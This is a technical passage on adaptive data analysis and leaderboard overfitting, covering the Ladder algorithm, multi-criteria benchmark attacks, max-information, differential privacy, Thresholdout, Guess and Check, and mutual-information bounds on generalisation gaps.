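With a step size of 0.05, this is about 285 bits for 100 submissions and 431 for 10,000. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, because in a longer competition it takes more bits to specify when each change happened, but no more changes are allowed.

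At most 2ᴮ models can appear across all possible transcripts, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the gap between test score and true accuracy to some ε for all of them at once. The best score is then within ε of the best true accuracy. The displayed score is within η of the best score, so the leaderboard error is at most ε + η. With 10,000 test examples, ε is 10.0 points for 100 submissions, which limits the leaderboard error to 15.0 points. For 10,000 submissions, ε is 12.3 points and the error is at most 17.3 points.

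A smaller step makes the display more precise but lets it change more often, which raises ε. Blum and Hardt balance precision against ε by making η proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, and the leaderboard error then has the same order. For 100 submissions and 10,000 examples, a step of 5 points is close to the best their formula allows. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance.

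Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simplifies the algorithm by removing the separate margin in the second step. The margin is unnecessary because rounding already makes the displayed score move in steps of η. The organiser can just round the highest score so far to the nearest multiple of η.

This makes the transcripts easier to count directly. With 5-point steps, a transcript is a sequence of t values that never decreases and uses only the 21 levels from 0% to 100%. There are C(t + 20, 20) such sequences, so a transcript takes 75 bits for 100 submissions and 205 for 10,000. Blum and Hardt's encoding therefore uses many more bits than necessary, and the direct count lowers ε to 5.3 points for 100 submissions and 8.5 for 10,000. The table compares the Ladder with the other kinds of feedback. Its bounds, in percentage points, apply to the gap of a model chosen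 after all the answers.

| Feedback from 10,000 test examples | Bits after 100 submissions | Bound | Bits after 10,000 submissions | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision accuracy | 1,329 | 21.5 | 132,879 | over 100 |
| Whole percentages | 666 | 15.3 | 66,582 | over 100 |
| Yes or no | 100 | 6.0 | 10,000 | 58.9 |
| Yes or no, stopping after five failures | 26 | 3.3 | 60 | 4.7 |
| Ladder with 5-point steps, Blum and Hardt's encoding | 285 | 10.0 | 431 | 12.3 |
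| Ladder with 5-point steps, direct count | 75 | 5.3 | 205 | 8.5 |

In return, developers give up seeing most of their scores. If a submission doesn't set a record, its developer can't tell whether it scored one point or thirty points below the best. Developers also can't use the Ladder to measure how much a model loses when they remove one component.

Blum and Hardt argue that a competition can do without those scores, and that giving them up makes the guarantee possible. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately estimate the performance of many more than n² adaptively chosen models. The Ladder avoids this limit by estimating only the best performance so far.

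### The Ladder in practice

An organiser may not know in advance which step size will suit a whole competition, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that doesn't need one. It compares the new model with the current best on each test example and calculates the standard error of the difference in their average losses. It displays the new result almost exactly if the improvement is larger than one standard error.

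Blum and Hardt tested this version on data from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. Kaggle had used 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples for the public leaderboard and the other 8,400 for the final, private one. They recalculated both leaderboards from the 1,785 submissions they could process. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one. These changes were too small to matter, since only two of the next nine public submissions differed significantly from the top one on the private data after a correction for multiple tests.

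The test shows that the Ladder would have done this competition little harm, but not whether it prevents overfitting, because the competition had hardly any. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones. Blum and Hardt had to simulate a deliberate attack to test the Ladder's protection against overfitting.

Zheng found a different attack that defeats the version without a step size. The attacker first submits equal numbers of zeros and ones as predicted labels, then swaps a zero and a one in each new submission. A swap that corrects both labels raises the score by 2/n. The two submissions differ on only two examples, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4/n and the improvement counts as significant. Each such swap reveals two labels, and the attacker can continue until the score is nearly perfect. The original proof doesn't cover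 this version, because without a fixed step size the displayed score can change thousands of times.

The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. With M accounts, Zheng's bound on the error grows like the cube root of M · log k / n, so extra accounts weaken the guarantee far more than extra submissions do. A participant who opens a new account for every submission sees a rounded score each time, just as on an ordinary leaderboard.

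Showing exact ranks instead of scores doesn't help either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who submits random labels from one, then flips a single label and submits the result from the other. The account that ranks higher has that label right. By alternating between the accounts, the attacker can learn every label in the test set, one at a time.

### When many models can each be the best

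Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may explain why people can often reuse test sets without much harm. Researchers who use the test set only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learn as little from it as the Ladder's users would. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this explanation can fail when there is more than one way to be the best.

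Benchmarks for language models usually cover several tasks, such as reasoning, coding and translation. Users who care about different tasks weight them differently, and each weighting has its own ranking. In Allouah and Duchi's model, a developer submits a model at each step and a user chooses a weighting. The leaderboard must then estimate the best weighted result among all models submitted so far. The Ladder solves this problem for a single criterion.

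In their two-dimensional example, the first of three models has error rates of 0.1 and 0.9 on two tasks, the second has 0.4 and 0.4, and the third has 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, their average errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second model sets a record and the third doesn't. But for a user who cares only about the second task, the errors are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the third model beats both others by at least 0.3. Each new model therefore improves on all earlier ones by at least 0.1 under some weighting, so a leaderboard that serves every user has to reveal something about all three.

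Frontier capacity is the length of the longest possible sequence in which every new set of error rates beats all the previous ones by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting. With one criterion, the capacity is about 1/γ, because each new error rate must be at least γ lower than the last. The Ladder's proof relies on the same limit. With d criteria and no restriction on the weights, the capacity can grow exponentially with d.

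Allouah and Duchi use a long sequence of this kind to extract information from the leaderboard. Their analyst wants to learn the population averages of a series of functions, choosing each function based on earlier answers. For each one, the analyst submits a model whose error rates follow the next entry in the sequence, with a small addition that depends on the function's average. The margin is wide enough that this model is still the best under its own weighting, whatever the average is. The leaderboard must therefore report the model's error rate, and the analyst subtracts the known part to obtain the average. The analyst can get an answer to every question this way, even though the leaderboard tracks only the best models.

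As a result, the test set has to be larger. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, the required sample size grows in proportion to log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the required size is of order √k. The best methods for estimating every model's performance need the same amount of data, so tracking only the best models no longer reduces the data needed. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 and √k by 10.

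These results don't specify the constants, but a simulation by the same researchers suggests that the number of criteria need not be very large. With 36 criteria, they constructed 4,096 pairs of error rates and weightings in which each model becomes the best in turn. At the largest number of submissions, the leaderboard's error was more than four times its error with a single weighting. Hiding the numbers and announcing only which model is best doesn't help, because an analyst can submit pairs of models and use the announced winners to narrow down an unknown average. The required sample size is therefore still of order √k.

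Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks, using archived results. For each benchmark, they chose two language models with different strengths and built thousands of routers, each of which uses a random rule to decide which model answers each question. They scored the routers on one part of the benchmark and combined the promising ones by majority vote into a final router. They then compared the results with those on a held-out part.

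They ran this attack with two kinds of feedback. With a single aggregate score, the attacker saw a result only when a router set a new overall record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. For each of 250 random splits of the data, they measured the largest difference between the best published result and the best result on the held-out part. The table gives the 90th percentile of these differences. A false winner is a final router that ranked first among the real models on the reused part but not on the held-out part. In each pair of figures, Pareto feedback comes first and the single score second.

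| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused examples | Average number of random routers that triggered feedback | Score gap, in points | False winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 1,018 / 2.2 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93.2% / 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 529 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88.4% / 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 12,964 / 0.008 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99.2% / 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 1,787 / 1.8 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61.2% |
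| Average | | | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95.2% / 48.5% |

The attacker submitted 2,048 models to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. Pareto feedback roughly doubled the average gap, partly because more routers triggered feedback. It exposed hundreds or thousands of results, whereas a single score hid almost all of the random variation among the routers. No final router ranked first on the held-out part in any trial.

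Some of the gap comes from ordinary differences between two samples. On HELM Lite, these differences must account for most of the 2.0-point gap, because the single score gave the attacker almost no feedback. The attacks were deliberate and used far more submissions than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal model development causes this kind of overfitting.

An organiser can reduce the leak by requiring a larger improvement before releasing a result. On HELM Capabilities, requiring a margin of half a percentage point lowered the rate of false winners from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score. Much larger margins made the published results less accurate again, because they also withheld real improvements.

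Allouah and Duchi's method, the Frontier Ladder, releases a noisy version of a model's results only if they beat the earlier ones by a margin γ under some permitted weighting. It has to consider every permitted weighting because a model that looks useless to the current user may be the best for the next. The number of releases can't exceed the frontier capacity, so the organiser can also limit them by permitting fewer weightings. If users may rank models on any one of d criteria but not on mixtures of them, the capacity is 1 + d · ⌊1/γ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For ten criteria and a margin of 5 points, that allows at most 201 releases, however many models developers submit.

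## Randomised answers and the chance of a large gap

An organiser can also protect a test set by adding random noise to each score, but counting transcripts does not account for this protection. If a server adds noise with a typical size of 20 percentage points to an accuracy and prints the result to ten decimal places, the developer learns very little about the test set from the answer. But the answer can take more than ten billion values, so a direct count assigns it more than 33 bits.

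The proof could instead treat the noise as fixed in advance, as it does with the analyst's random choices. Each answer then has 10,001 possible values again, one for each exact score, and counts as 13.3 bits. That is the same as for an exact score, so even very large noise doesn't improve the bound, because the count depends only on which answers are possible. To benefit from noise, a bound has to depend on how much more probable an answer is on some test sets than on others.

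### Max-information

Dwork and colleagues introduced such a measure, max-information, in their 2015 paper on holdout reuse. Let S be the random test set and Y the output of some procedure that examines it. The max-information between them is

I(S; Y) = log₂ of the largest value of P(S = s | Y = y) / P(S = s)

over all possible test sets s and outputs y. If it equals k bits, no output can make any particular test set more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it was before.

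Suppose a model has an even chance of scoring above 80% on the test set, and the developer asks whether it did. A truthful "yes" rules out half of the possibilities and makes the rest twice as likely, so the max-information is one bit. Now suppose the server gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The overall chance of a "yes" is still 1/2, but it is 3/4 for the test sets on which the model scores above 80%. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" makes those test sets 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1.5 times as likely, so the max-information falls to log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits, even though the answer is still one bit long.

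Rare outputs cause a difficulty. If the model has only a 1% chance of scoring above 80%, a truthful "yes" makes some test sets 100 times as likely. The max-information is then 6.6 bits, even though the developer will almost always hear "no". The approximate version solves this by ignoring events with a small total probability β. Let S′ be a fresh test set drawn independently of Y. The β-approximate max-information is

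I_β(S; Y) = log₂ of the largest value of [P((S, Y) is in O) − β] / P((S′, Y) is in O)

over all sets O of pairs whose probability P((S, Y) is in O) exceeds β. In the example, setting β to 0.01 reduces the cost from 6.6 bits to 0.014.

This definition leads directly to a bound on overfitting. Let O contain every pair of a test set and an output for which the final model's gap exceeds α. If the β-approximate max-information is at most k bits, rearranging the definition gives the paper's Theorem 13:

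P((S, Y) is in O) ≤ 2ᵏ · P((S′, Y) is in O) + β

On the right, the test set is independent of the output, so the final model counts as fixed in advance and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The chance of a large gap is therefore at most 2ᵏ · 2 · exp(−2nα²) + β. Solving for α shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|gap of the final model| ≤ √( (k · ln 2 + ln(2/(δ − β))) / (2n) )

The formula is nearly the same as the one for b bits of answers, except that β uses up part of the failure probability.

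Short outputs also have low approximate max-information. By Theorem 17, if Y has N possible values, its β-approximate max-information is at most log₂(N/β) bits. In the proof, an output is bad if some test set makes it at least N/β times as probable as it is overall. No probability exceeds 1, so a bad output has an overall probability of at most β/N. There are at most N bad outputs, so their total probability is at most β, which is small enough to ignore under the definition of β-approximate max-information. Every other output is less than N/β times as probable given any test set as it is overall, which gives the bound.

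With β = 0.01, this adds 6.6 bits to the transcript count. The bound after ten exact accuracies rises from 6.9 to 7.1 points, so counting alone is slightly better when all the answers are exact. Max-information is useful because it can combine exact answers with noisy ones.

If the output of one adaptive step makes a test set at most 2ᵏ times as likely and the output of the next makes it at most 2ʲ times as likely again, together they make it at most 2ᵏ⁺ʲ times as likely, so the exponents add. Dwork and colleagues prove in Theorem 15 that the ignored probabilities β add too. The second step's limit must hold for every earlier output and every possible distribution of test sets, because the first output has already changed which test sets are likely.

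If the developer uses an output to design a network, the network can't reveal more about the test set than the output did. If several outputs lead to the same network, the ratio for the network is an average of their ratios, so it can't exceed the largest. The organiser therefore only has to control the answers, not what the developer does with them.

### Differential privacy

An organiser needs a way to add noise that guarantees low max-information. Differential privacy provides one. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two test sets s and s′ that differ in one example and for any set of outputs R,

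P(A(s) is in R) ≤ e^ε · P(A(s′) is in R)

When ε is 0.01, changing one example can raise the probability of any result by at most about 1% of its original value. The definition applies to photographs and emails as well as to records about people.

To see why privacy limits overfitting, suppose someone replaces message 17 in the spam filter's test set with a fresh message. A private procedure would still choose each possible filter with nearly the same probability. The chosen filter therefore does almost as well, on average, on a fresh message as on message 17. The same holds for every other message, so the average gap is at most e^ε − 1, or about one percentage point when ε is 0.01. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) credits Frank McSherry with first suggesting this connection.

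An average gap of one point doesn't rule out an occasional large one. Theorem 20 of Dwork and colleagues does so, provided the examples are independent. It states that the β-approximate max-information of an ε-differentially private algorithm is at most

log₂ e · ( ε²n/2 + ε · √( n · ln(2/β) / 2 ) )

The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which implies that learning the output multiplies a test set's probability by the same factor as learning the test set multiplies the output's probability. For a fixed output, the logarithm of this factor is a function of the test set. Its average over random test sets is at most zero, and changing one example changes it by at most ε. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any function of independent examples that changes little when one example changes. It implies that the logarithm rarely exceeds a small multiple of ε√n. The bound also includes the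 term ε²n/2 because learning the output raises the probability of test sets that make that output more likely.

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 0.50 + 1.63 = 2.13, and multiplying by log₂ e gives 3.1 bits. A model chosen after seeing the output then has a gap of at most 1.7 points, compared with at most 2.5 points after seeing one exact accuracy.

The limit on the information revealed is much lower when the examples are independent. Without independence, the only guarantee comes from changing all n examples one at a time, which can multiply the probability of an answer by as much as e^(εn). This gives the limit in Theorem 19, εn · log₂ e bits, which is 144 bits here.

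### The price in accuracy

To make an accuracy private, a server can add noise from a Laplace distribution centred at zero with scale b. The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/b). Changing one example moves an accuracy by at most 1/n, which changes the probability of any noisy answer by a factor of at most e^(1/(nb)). The answer is therefore private with ε = 1/(nb). For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, b is one percentage point, and 95% of answers are within 3 points of the exact score.

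Like bits, the values of ε add up over answers, even when the developer chooses each query adaptively. To keep the total at 0.01 over ten queries, the server must give each query an ε of 0.001 and use a noise scale of 10 points. About 5% of answers are then off by more than 30 points, so the developer learns almost nothing about which model is better.

The organiser can add less noise and accept a larger gap. The table gives the result for ten adaptive queries on 10,000 examples, with β = 0.01 and a total failure probability of 0.05. Theorem 20 applies to the ten answers together because they form the output of one private algorithm.

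| Noise scale, in points | Range containing 95% of noise, in points | Total ε | Cost in bits | Bound on the final model's gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | ±15 | 0.02 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | ±6 | 0.05 | 29.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 | ±3 | 0.1 | 95.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | ±1.5 | 0.2 | 335.5 | 10.9 |
| No noise | 0 | – | 139.5 | 7.1 |

With half a point of noise, Theorem 20 gives a worse bound than the one for exact answers. The noise doesn't make overfitting easier, but the theorem's estimate is poor when ε is large, and the organiser can then use the transcript count instead. A noise scale of 2 points gives a bound half as large as the one for exact answers, but the developer has to make ten decisions with scores that may be several points off.

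### Short answers and private answers

A short answer is not necessarily private. If a developer asks whether message 17 is spam, a truthful answer takes one bit, but changing that message's label can change the probability of a "yes" from 0 to 1, so no value of ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy. The definition is this strict because it protects every example individually. Revealing one label does little harm to the test set as a whole, and it at most doubles the number of possible transcripts.

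An answer can also be private without being short. A noisy accuracy can have any number of decimal places, and a private algorithm may return a table with thousands of noisy entries. The noise makes the answer private by keeping each output's probability nearly the same when one example changes.

Both kinds of answer have low approximate max-information, so an organiser can combine them. Suppose a developer receives one noisy accuracy with ε = 0.01 and then three exact ones. If we ignore a probability of 0.01 at each stage, the noisy answer contributes 3.1 bits and the exact ones contribute 46.5. The total is 49.6 bits, and the final model's gap is at most 4.4 points.

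The order of the steps matters because the 3.1-bit figure requires independent examples, and the examples are no longer independent once the exact scores are known. If the noisy answer came last, the addition rule would have to use Theorem 19's 144 bits instead, and the bound would be 8.3 points.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer uses up the privacy budget even when the developer hasn't overfitted. Thresholdout avoids this by comparing the test set with the training set. Like SparseValidate, it uses up its budget only when a check fails.

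The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget of B failures. A query is any function that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as whether a model labels it correctly. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw Laplace noise with scale 2σ and add it to T to get a noisy threshold.
2. When a query arrives, stop if the failure budget has run out. Otherwise, calculate the query's average on the training set and on the test set.
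3. Draw fresh Laplace noise with scale 4σ and add it to the noisy threshold for this comparison only.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than this amount, return the training average.
5. If they differ by more, return the test average plus Laplace noise with scale σ. Subtract one from the failure budget and draw a new noisy threshold.

When a query passes, the developer receives a number they could have calculated from the training data. The noise in the comparison hides whether a particular example decided the outcome. Dwork and colleagues show that the whole interaction is private with ε = 2B/(σn). The number of queries doesn't appear in this formula, so passes use up no privacy budget.

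Theorem 25 turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the organiser wants every answer to be within τ of the true average for up to m queries, with failure probability β. The theorem sets T to 3τ/4 and σ to τ/(96 · ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the truth as long as fewer than B queries have had training averages that were wrong by more than τ/2. The required number of test examples is of order

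(ln(m/β)/τ²) · min( B, √( B · ln( ln(m/β)/τ ) ) )

Since m appears only inside logarithms, the number of queries a developer can ask is exponential in n. The number of failures can grow almost as fast as n².

The constants make the theorem impractical at ordinary sizes. For 1,000 queries, five failures, a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 0.05, the proof requires about 35 million test examples. For the same numbers of queries and failures, counting transcripts gave a bound of 5.3 points with 10,000 examples, when each failure came with a rounded score. That bound covers only the gap on the test set, not the further error that a threshold allows, but this omission can't explain a 3,500-fold difference in the number of examples.

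### The experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn, like the data in Freedman's regressions. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 test points, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution. They chose each label by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their simulated analyst calculated how strongly each attribute correlated with the label on each set. It kept an attribute if both correlations had the same sign and were at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation for pure noise. It then took the kept attributes that had the strongest training correlations and combined them in a vote. With 500 attributes and an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the test set. Over 100 repetitions, the standard deviation was below half a percentage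 point.

A short calculation explains the 63%. By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both tests. Each has a correlation of about 0.015 with the test labels, too weak to be useful alone. Together they shift the vote towards the correct label by about 7.6 units, while the vote's random variation has a standard deviation of about 22. A normal distribution with that shift and standard deviation has 63% of its probability on the correct side of zero.

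The transcript count allows for overfitting on this scale. About 3,200 attributes pass the training test, and the test set then provides one keep-or-drop decision for each. These decisions carry at most 3,200 bits, which gives a bound of 33 points, compared with an actual gap of 13.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04. When the data are pure noise, an attribute's training and test correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so Thresholdout returns the training correlation for most attributes. The test set therefore has little influence on which attributes enter the vote. The resulting classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the test set, and Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of its accuracy.

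In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real relationship with the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection didn't hide the real pattern. In both experiments, the researchers used Gaussian noise and smaller parameters than their proof requires. The results therefore support the method, but not the guarantee in Theorem 25.

### How the error grows with the number of noisy answers

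When the answers are exact averages, the worst-case error after k adaptive queries is of order √(k/n). Noise reduces this to k^(1/4)/√n. Smith notes that simply adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n to every answer achieves this rate.

The proof uses a looser definition of privacy. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(A(s) is in R) ≤ e^ε · P(A(s′) is in R) + δ

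for all s and s′ that differ in one example. Here δ is a very small probability with which the ordinary limit may fail. The strict version, with δ = 0, goes by the name of pure differential privacy, and the looser one by approximate differential privacy. Under the looser definition, the total ε for k answers grows roughly like √k instead of k, because the effects of separate noise draws partly cancel.

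The fourth root comes from balancing two errors. Noise of size σ makes each answer private with ε of about 1/(nσ), so k answers have a total ε of about √k/(nσ). The gap is about as large as this total, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each answer is wrong by about σ from noise and about √k/(nσ) from overfitting. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives σ = k^(1/4)/√n. For 100 queries on 10,000 examples, this is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 10 for √(k/n). For 10,000 queries, it is 10 points instead of 100.

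In 2014, Dwork and colleagues published the first proof, which needed about √k/α^2.5 examples for an error of α. Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/α², which corresponds to an error of k^(1/4)/√n. For a target error of 5 percentage points, this reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their result also covers any statistic that changes by at most 1/n when one example changes, even if it isn't an average.

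Bassily and colleagues had to show that large gaps are rare, not just that the average gap is small. They imagine an extra algorithm, called a monitor, that takes the outputs of many runs of the same private procedure on independent datasets. It compares the answers with the true averages and picks the worst one. If each run had a 1% chance of a large error, at least one of 100 runs would probably have one, and the monitor would pick it. But the monitor's only access to the datasets is through private outputs, so its choice is private too, and a private algorithm can't reliably pick a query that overfits. Large errors must therefore be rare in each run.

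### Significance tests after noisy answers

The k^(1/4) result applies to averages and similar statistics, but not to p-values, which can change sharply when one example changes. Max-information covers p-values as well, because it limits the probability of any bad event. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) shows that if a selection procedure has β-approximate max-information of k bits, a researcher who wants a false-alarm rate of at most α should accept only p-values below (α − β)/2ᵏ. For the 3.1-bit private answer, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0048.

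Dwork and colleagues had proved their max-information bound only for pure privacy. Rogers and colleagues extended it to approximate privacy with independent examples, where the bound on max-information is of order ε²n + n√(δ/ε) bits. Under approximate privacy, the total ε of k private tests grows only with √k, so a researcher can run roughly the square of the number of tests that pure privacy allows for the same correction. The ignored probability β includes a term of order n√(δ/ε), so δ has to be extremely small. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, keeping this term near 0.01 requires a δ of about 10⁻¹⁴, ignoring constants.

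Rogers and colleagues also found that a step with approximate privacy can safely come before steps with short outputs, but not always after them. They construct a procedure with a short output and one with approximate privacy that, run in that order, reveal the entire dataset. The first output makes the examples dependent, and the second procedure can use this dependence. With pure privacy, Theorem 19 still gives a bound, because it holds for every distribution of datasets.

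### From better rates to usable bounds

These results had little effect on practice. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) say a major reason is that the bounds improve on splitting the data only when the dataset is enormous. The monitor argument gives the right rate but large constants, so they replaced it with a simpler proof.

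Suppose that, after the analyst has received all the answers, we replace the dataset with one drawn at random according to how likely each dataset is given those answers. The replacement and the answers have the same joint distribution as the original dataset and the answers, so if the answers are usually close to the averages on the original, they are also usually close to the averages on the replacement. The answers were fixed before the replacement was drawn, so they must be close to the averages expected on a replacement. Privacy ensures that these expected averages are close to the true averages, and adding the two distances bounds the total error.

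With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.05, the resulting formula for Gaussian noise limits the error of every answer to 15 percentage points for ten queries, 28 for 100 and 53 for 1,000. Splitting the data so that each query gets its own part gives limits of 5.5, 20 and 73 points. Noise starts to give the tighter bound at a little over 300 queries, when both bounds are about 38 points. To guarantee errors of at most 10 points for that many queries, an organiser would need roughly 150,000 examples. Jung and colleagues show that the earlier proofs need far larger datasets still.

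Rogers, Roth and colleagues give a more practical method, Guess and Check, in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. It splits the data at random into two parts. Any algorithm, even one with no useful guarantee of its own, can use the first part to guess each answer and state a margin of error. The second part is a holdout for checking the guess. If the guess is close enough to the holdout's answer, the analyst receives the guess and its margin. Otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout's answer, rounded as coarsely as the stated margin allows, because coarser rounding reveals less about the holdout. If even the finest rounding would make the margin invalid, the method stops.

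The guarantee comes from counting transcripts. If f of the first i − 1 guesses failed, and the method rounded the replacement answers to multiples of γ₁, …, γ_f, the number of possible transcripts is about

C(i − 1, f) · (1/γ₁) · … · (1/γ_f)

For five failures in 1,000 queries with rounding to whole percentages, this comes to 76 bits, the same as for SparseValidate with rounded scores. Guess and Check divides the failure probability in advance among all possible numbers of queries and failures, so the organiser doesn't have to set a limit on either. Thresholdout also compares a guess with a holdout, but its guess is always the training average. Guess and Check can use noisy answers as guesses, including Thresholdout's, which tend to overfit less and so fail the check less often.

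Rogers and colleagues tested the method with up to 40,000 queries. Queries 4, 9, 16 and every later perfect square were built from earlier answers in order to overfit, and the rest were not adaptive. Guess and Check with Gaussian noise improved on the best worst-case bounds for the same noise by a factor of about 100. It also beat data splitting and rounded answers on datasets of 2,000 examples or more. In one test, where the true averages were 0.9 and the target margin was 5 points, the worst-case bounds couldn't guarantee even a single answer.

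These gains depend on the analyst's behaviour. Adaptive queries became rarer as the test went on, and the researchers tuned each method to this pattern. An analyst who overfits more often would cause more failures, and each failure multiplies the number of possible transcripts. The stated margins would remain valid, but the method would answer fewer queries before it had to stop.

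## Mutual information and the average gap

Transcript counts and max-information are both worst-case measures. The first is the number of answers that could occur, and the second depends on the largest factor by which an answer could raise a test set's probability. Most answers reveal much less than the most revealing one. Mutual information averages over all the answers, which often gives a smaller figure but a weaker guarantee.

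### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of an answer Y measures how unpredictable it is:

H(Y) = sum over all values y of P(Y = y) · log( 1 / P(Y = y) )

Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of one bit if both replies are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if "yes" has a 1% chance.

The mutual information between a test set S and an answer Y is

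I(S; Y) = average of log( P(S = s | Y = y) / P(S = s) )

taken over the test sets and answers that actually occur together. The ratio is the same one that defines max-information, which uses its largest value. If the server adds no noise, the test set determines the answer and the mutual information equals the answer's entropy. Noise lowers it. When a server gives the wrong reply to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question a quarter of the time, the max-information is 0.58 bits and the mutual information is 0.19.

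### The bound and its proof

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bounded the average gap in terms of mutual information when the analyst chooses from a finite list of models. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to infinite lists. For a final model chosen after seeing Y, with I in nats,

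|average gap| ≤ √( I(S; Y) / (2n) )

The proof compares two situations. In the real one, the analyst's answers come from the test set that scores the final model. In the imaginary one, they come from a different test set, so the model and the test set are independent. Let F be any quantity that depends on the test set and the answers. A standard inequality, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, limits how much larger F can be in the real situation:

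real average of F ≤ I(S; Y) + ln( imaginary average of exp(F) )

Now let F be λ times the gap, for some positive number λ. In the imaginary situation the model counts as fixed in advance, and the calculation behind Hoeffding's inequality shows that the last term is at most λ²/(8n). If g is the real average gap, then

λg ≤ I(S; Y) + λ²/(8n)

Setting λ to 4ng gives 2ng² ≤ I(S; Y), which rearranges to the bound. The same argument with the sign reversed covers negative gaps.

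The eight yes-or-no answers that determined the tenth spam filter have a total entropy of at most eight bits, or 5.5 nats. The bound on the filter's average gap is therefore 1.7 points, while the true average is 0.45.

Positive and negative gaps can cancel in this average. Xu and Raginsky also bound the average absolute gap by √( (I + ln 2) / (2n) ). With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.6 points if the answers reveal nothing, and it approaches the first bound as the information grows.

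Like bits of transcript, mutual information adds up over adaptive queries, with each answer adding what it reveals beyond the earlier ones. Russo and Zou suggest that an analyst set an information budget in advance, based on the size of the dataset and the bias they can tolerate, and stop querying when it runs out.

### Likely answers and possible answers

Suppose a developer scores 100 models on 10,000 test examples, with each model guessing between two classes at random, then uses the scores to build a final model. A transcript count assigns 13.3 bits to each score. But the number of correct guesses follows a bell curve centred on 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so it almost always falls between 4,800 and 5,200, and its entropy is only about 7.7 bits.

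The 100 scores together have an entropy of at most 769 bits, or 533 nats, which limits the average gap to 16.3 points. If each score had an entropy of 13.3 bits, the limit would be 21.5 points. More accurate models have more predictable scores, so the entropy of each score falls to 6.5 bits for a model with a true accuracy of 95%.

Scores of similar models reveal even less, because each one is partly predictable from the others. Reversing the spam filter's verdict on one borderline kind of message typically changes the number of correct answers by about 14. The first version's score has an entropy of 7.4 bits, and once the developer knows it, each of the other eight adds at most 5.9. The nine scores therefore reveal at most about 54 bits, compared with the 120 obtained by counting possible transcripts. Even if the developer used them in the most harmful way possible, the average gap would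 be at most 4.3 points.

Mutual information also depends on how clear the best choice is. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 models. If all are equally likely to win, the winner's identity has an entropy of 6.9 nats, and its average gap is at most 1.9 points. If one model wins 99% of the time and the others share the remaining 1% equally, the entropy falls to 0.13 nats and the bound to 0.25 points, because the choice hardly depends on the sample. Russo and Zou point out that max-information rises here even though the choice depends less on the sample. It goes from 10.0 to 16.6 bits, because a rare win by one of the other models would reveal a lot about the sample.

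They checked the effect in a simulation with 1,000 statistics, of which 999 were pure noise and one had a real signal. As they strengthened the signal, both the information bound and the actual bias of the largest statistic fell.

Not all information about a dataset causes overfitting. Russo and Zou's version of the bound counts only what the analyst's choice reveals about the candidates' scores. For example, a biologist might measure many biomarkers, pick the one that varies most between patients, and report its average. The choice depends heavily on the data, but if the measurements are normally distributed, a sample's variance reveals nothing about its average, so the reported figure is unbiased. Xu and Raginsky's version counts everything the choice reveals about the dataset. It is often easier to calculate but can be much larger.

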